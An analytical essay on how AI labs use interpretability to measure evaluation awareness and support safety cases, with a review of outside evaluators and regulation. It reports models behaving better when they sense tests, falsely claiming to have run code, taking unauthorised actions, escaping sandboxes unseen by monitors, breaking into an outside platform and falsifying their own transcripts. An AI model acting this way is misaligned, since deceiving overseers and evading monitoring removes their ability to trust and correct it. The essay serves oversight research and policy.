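Most of Anthropic's published internal measurements concern evaluation awareness. Anthropic had good reason to study this in Claude Sonnet 4.5 because, in 2025 tests, the model often recognised alignment tests as tests and behaved unusually well when it did. Anthropic's researchers found internal representations connected with this recognition, suppressed them and reran the tests. Suppressing some of them made misaligned behaviour more common, but Anthropic still released Sonnet 4.5, describing it as its most aligned frontier model so far. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda named this work as an influence on how Google DeepMind's team now approaches interpretability.

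A model may pass a test because it generally behaves well or because it detects that it is being observed. Unlike ordinary tests, the experiment can distinguish between these explanations. If misbehaviour rises when researchers suppress the model's representation of being observed, and random changes of the same size do not have the same effect, the second explanation gains support. If nothing changes, the researchers may have suppressed too little.

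Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model commented on being tested about 30% more often than Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card. Anthropic attributed the increase more to extra refusals and changes in their phrasing than to any large change in how the model reasoned about tests. Counting such remarks is therefore an unreliable measure of awareness. The activations also showed awareness that the model had not put into words, with internal signs of it in about 29% of transcripts, according to remio's *Claude Mythos Suspected It Was Being Tested in 29% of Sessions*. Anthropic also studied what happened when it suppressed these representations, as Yalvaçer explains in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*.

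By September, Anthropic was using natural language autoencoders, the tools that turn activations into written descriptions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an AI investigator that read transcripts alongside these descriptions. It looked for places where the model's internal state differed from what the model wrote. (Fable and Mythos are Anthropic's two names for the same underlying model. Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse and is open to everyone, while Mythos is for approved organisations.)

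In one transcript, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that its second version "wins decisively" in its test runs. It had no tools for running code, so a reader could tell from the transcript alone that the claim was false. The descriptions also included the phrase "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment", which suggests a lie rather than a mistake. The distinction is useful because the two may call for different changes to training.

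In another transcript, the model supported a lonely user well over many simulated months. The descriptions referred to a "reward-model scoring example", though nobody in the conversation had mentioned graders. The investigator also found cases where the model thought a test was fake and took an unauthorised action anyway, and others where it seemed to have decided on a harmful action before reasoning about whether to take it.

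Anthropic concluded that none of these patterns indicated significant misalignment. That may be right, but the analysis could not have supported a much stronger conclusion. The investigator mostly read transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged, so it was unlikely to find misaligned reasoning that did not show in the model's behaviour. All the activations came from an early snapshot, and training continued afterwards. Fable and Mythos have identical weights, so an internal finding about one applies to the other, but applying a finding from the early snapshot to either model requires further argument.

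### Counting awareness and measuring its effect

Anthropic published a measure of evaluation awareness for Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November 2026. An AI judge rated each transcript from the main behavioural audit from 1 to 10, using an investigator's findings about the model's internals. A score of 6 or more meant that those findings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

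cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either size or direction. The objection is a strong one, and some arithmetic shows how much depends on the missing estimate. Let *q* be the share of transcripts in which awareness shapes a choice. The overall rate of misbehaviour is then

*r* = *q* × *m*(aware) + (1 − *q*) × *m*(unaware)

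where *m* is the rate in each group. Suppose the audit finds misbehaviour in 1% of transcripts, and that awareness prevented all of it in the aware group. Every case then came from the other 57% of transcripts, where the rate was 1/0.57, or about 1.75%. If the aware group would otherwise have behaved like the rest, the true rate is also 1.75%, and the audit understated it by less than half.

However, the two groups are probably not alike. Mythos Preview clearly voiced awareness of being tested mainly in the most extreme scenarios, such as one in which a misaligned AI had supposedly stolen the model, and in scenarios that hinted at a test. These may be the scenarios in which an unaware model would misbehave most. In the worst case, it would have misbehaved in all of the 43%, and the true rate would be 44%. Rerunning the 43% with awareness suppressed could considerably narrow the range of 1.75%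 to 44%.

A model's belief that it is being tested can also make its behaviour worse. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems during a cybersecurity test while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model still took offensive actions, though it acknowledged more often that it might do real harm. Researchers who suppressed a model's belief that it was in a test might therefore see more misbehaviour in one scenario and less in another, and averaging the results could hide both effects even if they were large.

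Comparing the test scores with scores from ordinary use would also help, because a difference between the two undermines the test. If the same judge gave high awareness scores to 43% of real conversations, the model would be unable to tell tests from use, and its test results would be more trustworthy.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases in the institute's tests. This is compatible with Anthropic's much lower figure of 43%, because a model can consider the possibility without letting it affect a choice. But if awareness did shape behaviour in 96% of cases, the correction in the example would rise from 1.75 to 25, and only one transcript in 25 would be left for the estimate.

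### How much the stated conclusions depend on it

The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has eight main claims. In outline, they form a tree like this:

- Goal: The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low.
  - Claim 1: The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.
  - Claim 2: The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
  - Claim 3: Severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely.
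    - Claim 3.1: Experience with earlier models makes it unlikely.
    - Claim 3.2: Experience with adversarially designed training makes it somewhat unlikely.
    - Claim 3.3: The training these models received is somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
    - Claim 3.4: The alignment assessment makes it unlikely.
  - Claim 4: The expected harm from unnoticed misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low.
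  - Claims 5 and 6: Safeguards have some chance of preventing catastrophic harm if the models are misaligned.
  - Claims 7 and 8: The threat modelling is sufficient, and the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

Internal evidence enters mainly through Claim 3.4. The system card for Mythos 5.1 puts its white-box analysis (the examination of the model's internals) in a section on whether the alignment assessment is reliable. The analysis therefore works like the confidence argument at an assurance claim point, because it supports trust in the behavioural tests rather than supporting the top goal directly. This seems the right place for it, given how little anyone knows about the tools' detection rates.

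The conclusion could therefore also hold without the internal evidence. When Anthropic updated the argument for Mythos 5.1, it acknowledged that the evidence for Claim 3.4 was somewhat weaker than before because staff had used the new model less. It kept the same confidence in Claim 3, reasoning that several subclaims support it. But those subclaims share a weakness. Experience with earlier models is reassuring only if earlier assessments would have caught serious misalignment, so if evaluation awareness distorted those assessments too, Claims 3.1 and 3.4 both fail. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

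Events outside the laboratory influenced the stated risk more. In August, Anthropic raised its assessment from "very low" to "low" because of the cybersecurity incidents, even though it thought its arguments probably still supported a lower level. The level remained "low" for Mythos 5.2, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agreed. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he complains that such judgements are "ultimately" a matter of "vibes", because Anthropic gathers a lot of data without stating which results would change its mind. The complaint also applies to the white-box findings. If consequential test awareness in 43% of transcripts is compatible with low risk, an assessor should know what percentage would be too high.

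Anthropic relied heavily on an activation probe and a second classifier to justify the public release of Fable 5.1, which had the strongest hacking abilities of any model it had yet offered. The probe screens all traffic to the model for cybersecurity content and passes anything suspicious to the classifier. On most interfaces, the older Opus 4.8 then answers the requests that the system flags. All of Anthropic's tests of hacking ability consistently triggered these safeguards, so the company concluded that Fable 5.1 gives its users no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does. It did not report separate hacking scores for Fable 5.1.

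Real attackers will try to evade the probe, but the test tasks included no such attempts, so the conclusion does not account for evasion. Anthropic addresses this with attempts to break the safeguards, and based on the results it describes breaking them as extremely difficult but not impossible.

### Google and OpenAI

Google has published less about what it finds inside its models when deciding whether to release them. Its reported findings for Gemini 4 Argon were about behaviour. The model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, though in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training. The lesson from the training run in which a penalty was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning also concerned output. Google does use probes to detect requests for cyberattacks, so its use of internal evidence, like Anthropic's, is clearest where the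 hazard is misuse.

In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases. It now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The measures it describes include training frontier models without live internet access, having its strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds. None of these measures requires examining the model's internals. They support the claim that a misaligned model could not do much damage, but do not show whether the model is misaligned.

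The lack of evidence from model internals is clearest in the investigation of OpenAI's most serious incident. In July 2026, agents in one of its cybersecurity tests escaped their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched the 91-page report by the independent evaluator METR and OpenAI's 51-page report for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic", and found none of these words in either. The investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning.

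The transcripts were unreliable evidence because the agents had researched how to edit or delete them. METR found small falsified passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out that it had missed more convincing ones. Activations would have been a useful second source of evidence, but interpretability tools might not have worked well enough on these agents. Henry quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team as saying that most techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", including agents' behaviour in complex environments.

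OpenAI wrote in its own report that the monitor it has since deployed, which reads written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company may also want more tools for examining model internals, since The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that it has discussed buying or working with Goodfire, the interpretability company.

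### What outside reviewers concluded

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 that the model had no dangerous coherent goals and could not undermine the assessment that looked for them. METR (2026), which has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It mainly disagreed about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, because evaluation awareness might have weakened the results and the assessment had missed some minor misaligned behaviour. It recommended deeper study of evaluation awareness. METR added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer deciding before release would not have that evidence.

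METR was more critical in October 2026. Its best guess was again that Anthropic had rated the risk correctly, this time as "low", but it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to safeguards or alignment training. It called the August report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

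METR accepted an inability argument and declined to rely on the alignment argument, which internal evidence supports. The inability argument gets weaker as models improve. Mythos 5.1 was the first model to beat Mythos Preview on Anthropic's tests of covert capability. In one test, an agent must complete a harmful side task on a real Linux machine without a monitor flagging it as suspicious. With extended reasoning turned off, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 22% of attempts, compared with 15% for Mythos Preview against an older monitor. With reasoning turned on, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 13.9%. Anthropic judged that Claim 1 was not significantly weaker, partly because it had upgraded the monitor.

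AISI's tests support the same conclusion. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a limit of about six minutes for earlier models. None of that work would be visible to a monitor that reads written reasoning.

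AISI also told models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. Because AISI had turned off the model's safeguards and told it to escape, the results measure what the model can do under instruction, which is the ability an inability argument has to rule out.

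Lindsey writes that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI has reported a similar loss of monitorability between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. If models do more of their reasoning silently, tools that read activations become more necessary, whether or not they are ready. These trends explain much of Anthropic's recent change of direction in interpretability.

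Lindsey gives a mixed account of how ready interpretability tools are. Translating a model's internal activity into text is proving tractable, but completely explaining its mechanisms is not. Anthropic already runs monitors based on these translation tools in production, though not as its primary defence. This is consistent with the system cards, which use descriptions of activations to check other evidence and do not base any main claim on them alone.

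### What laws and company policies require

Neither of the two legal regimes that matter most to frontier developers explicitly requires interpretability evidence. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of those risks and the role outside evaluators played. The Act lets them choose their methods.

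The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories whose models pose systemic risks agree to carry out state-of-the-art evaluations and to explain to the EU's AI Office why they consider the remaining risks acceptable. The Code gives benchmarks and red-teaming as examples of suitable evaluations, and a developer can probably satisfy the Code today with behavioural tests alone. But what counts as "state of the art" changes over time, like "reasonably practicable" in Hawkins's account of PAS 8800, and a company might eventually have to explain why it had not used interpretability methods.

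Anthropic describes how it complies with both regimes in a Frontier Compliance Framework. Its separate Responsible Scaling Policy commits it to evaluate its models regularly against thresholds for catastrophic risk and to publish the findings. Anthropic could meet this commitment without white-box analysis, so its reporting on model internals goes beyond it.

In its guidance for aircraft, EASA expects applicants to document their explanation methods and use them to look for unintended behaviour. A similar rule for frontier models might achieve little at present, because a developer could satisfy it with a few pages of feature labels. It would be more useful to require developers to estimate how much evaluation awareness affects their alignment results. They could suppress the awareness, compare the results with real traffic or use some better method, but they could no longer report the awareness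 without estimating its effect.

### Who can check the evidence

Anyone can test a released model's behaviour by sending it prompts. An outsider would need the model's weights, or special access to a computer that runs them, to repeat an analysis of its activations. If the analysis used a natural language autoencoder, they would also need the pair of models that Anthropic trained to produce the descriptions. Anthropic released a transcript from one of its cybersecurity incidents so that others could build on its analysis, but the transcript does not include the model's activations.

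Selected reviewers see more material than the public does. With its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR began reading material that Anthropic withholds from its published risk reports.

| Review | What the reviewers received |
|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic's pilot risk report, October 2025 | Redacted and unredacted drafts, and other material |
| METR on the Opus 4.6 report, March 2026 | The unredacted report and other non-public material |
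| METR on Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research, before its release in September 2026 | 10 business days of access through an interface that showed the model's reasoning, scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview |
| METR and Redwood Research on OpenAI's July incident | Six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, but no chance to query the main model |

Access to unpublished evidence can change a reviewer's conclusions. In October, examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

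Certification bodies do not usually repeat an applicant's whole analysis either. The FAA, for example, judged Collins Aerospace's altitude network from the company's own submission. But unlike METR, a certifier can request more evidence and withhold approval until it arrives. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that one section of the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion, and Opus 4.6 stayed on the market. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, seven weeks before METR published its assessment of the August report.

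Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, through its interface or by other technical means, including its source code. It is unclear whether officials could make good use of the model's activations, since few people outside the companies have experience with frontier-scale models.

Outsiders could test a developer's interpretability tools without having the model's weights. An evaluator could send the company training data for perhaps 20 altered copies of a model, some with a planted objective and some without. One team at the company would train the copies, and its interpretability team, knowing nothing about the data, would report which copies had an objective and what it was. The evaluator would then score the answers and publish the detection and false-alarm rates, which would be better evidence of how well the tools work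 than any number of selected transcripts. The company would have to keep the two teams apart, and the evaluator might want to be on site to check that it did.

Investigators cannot examine a model that no longer exists in a usable form. METR could not query the main model in the July incident, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. A developer could avoid this problem cheaply by keeping every model involved in a serious incident, along with the records investigators would need to rerun it.
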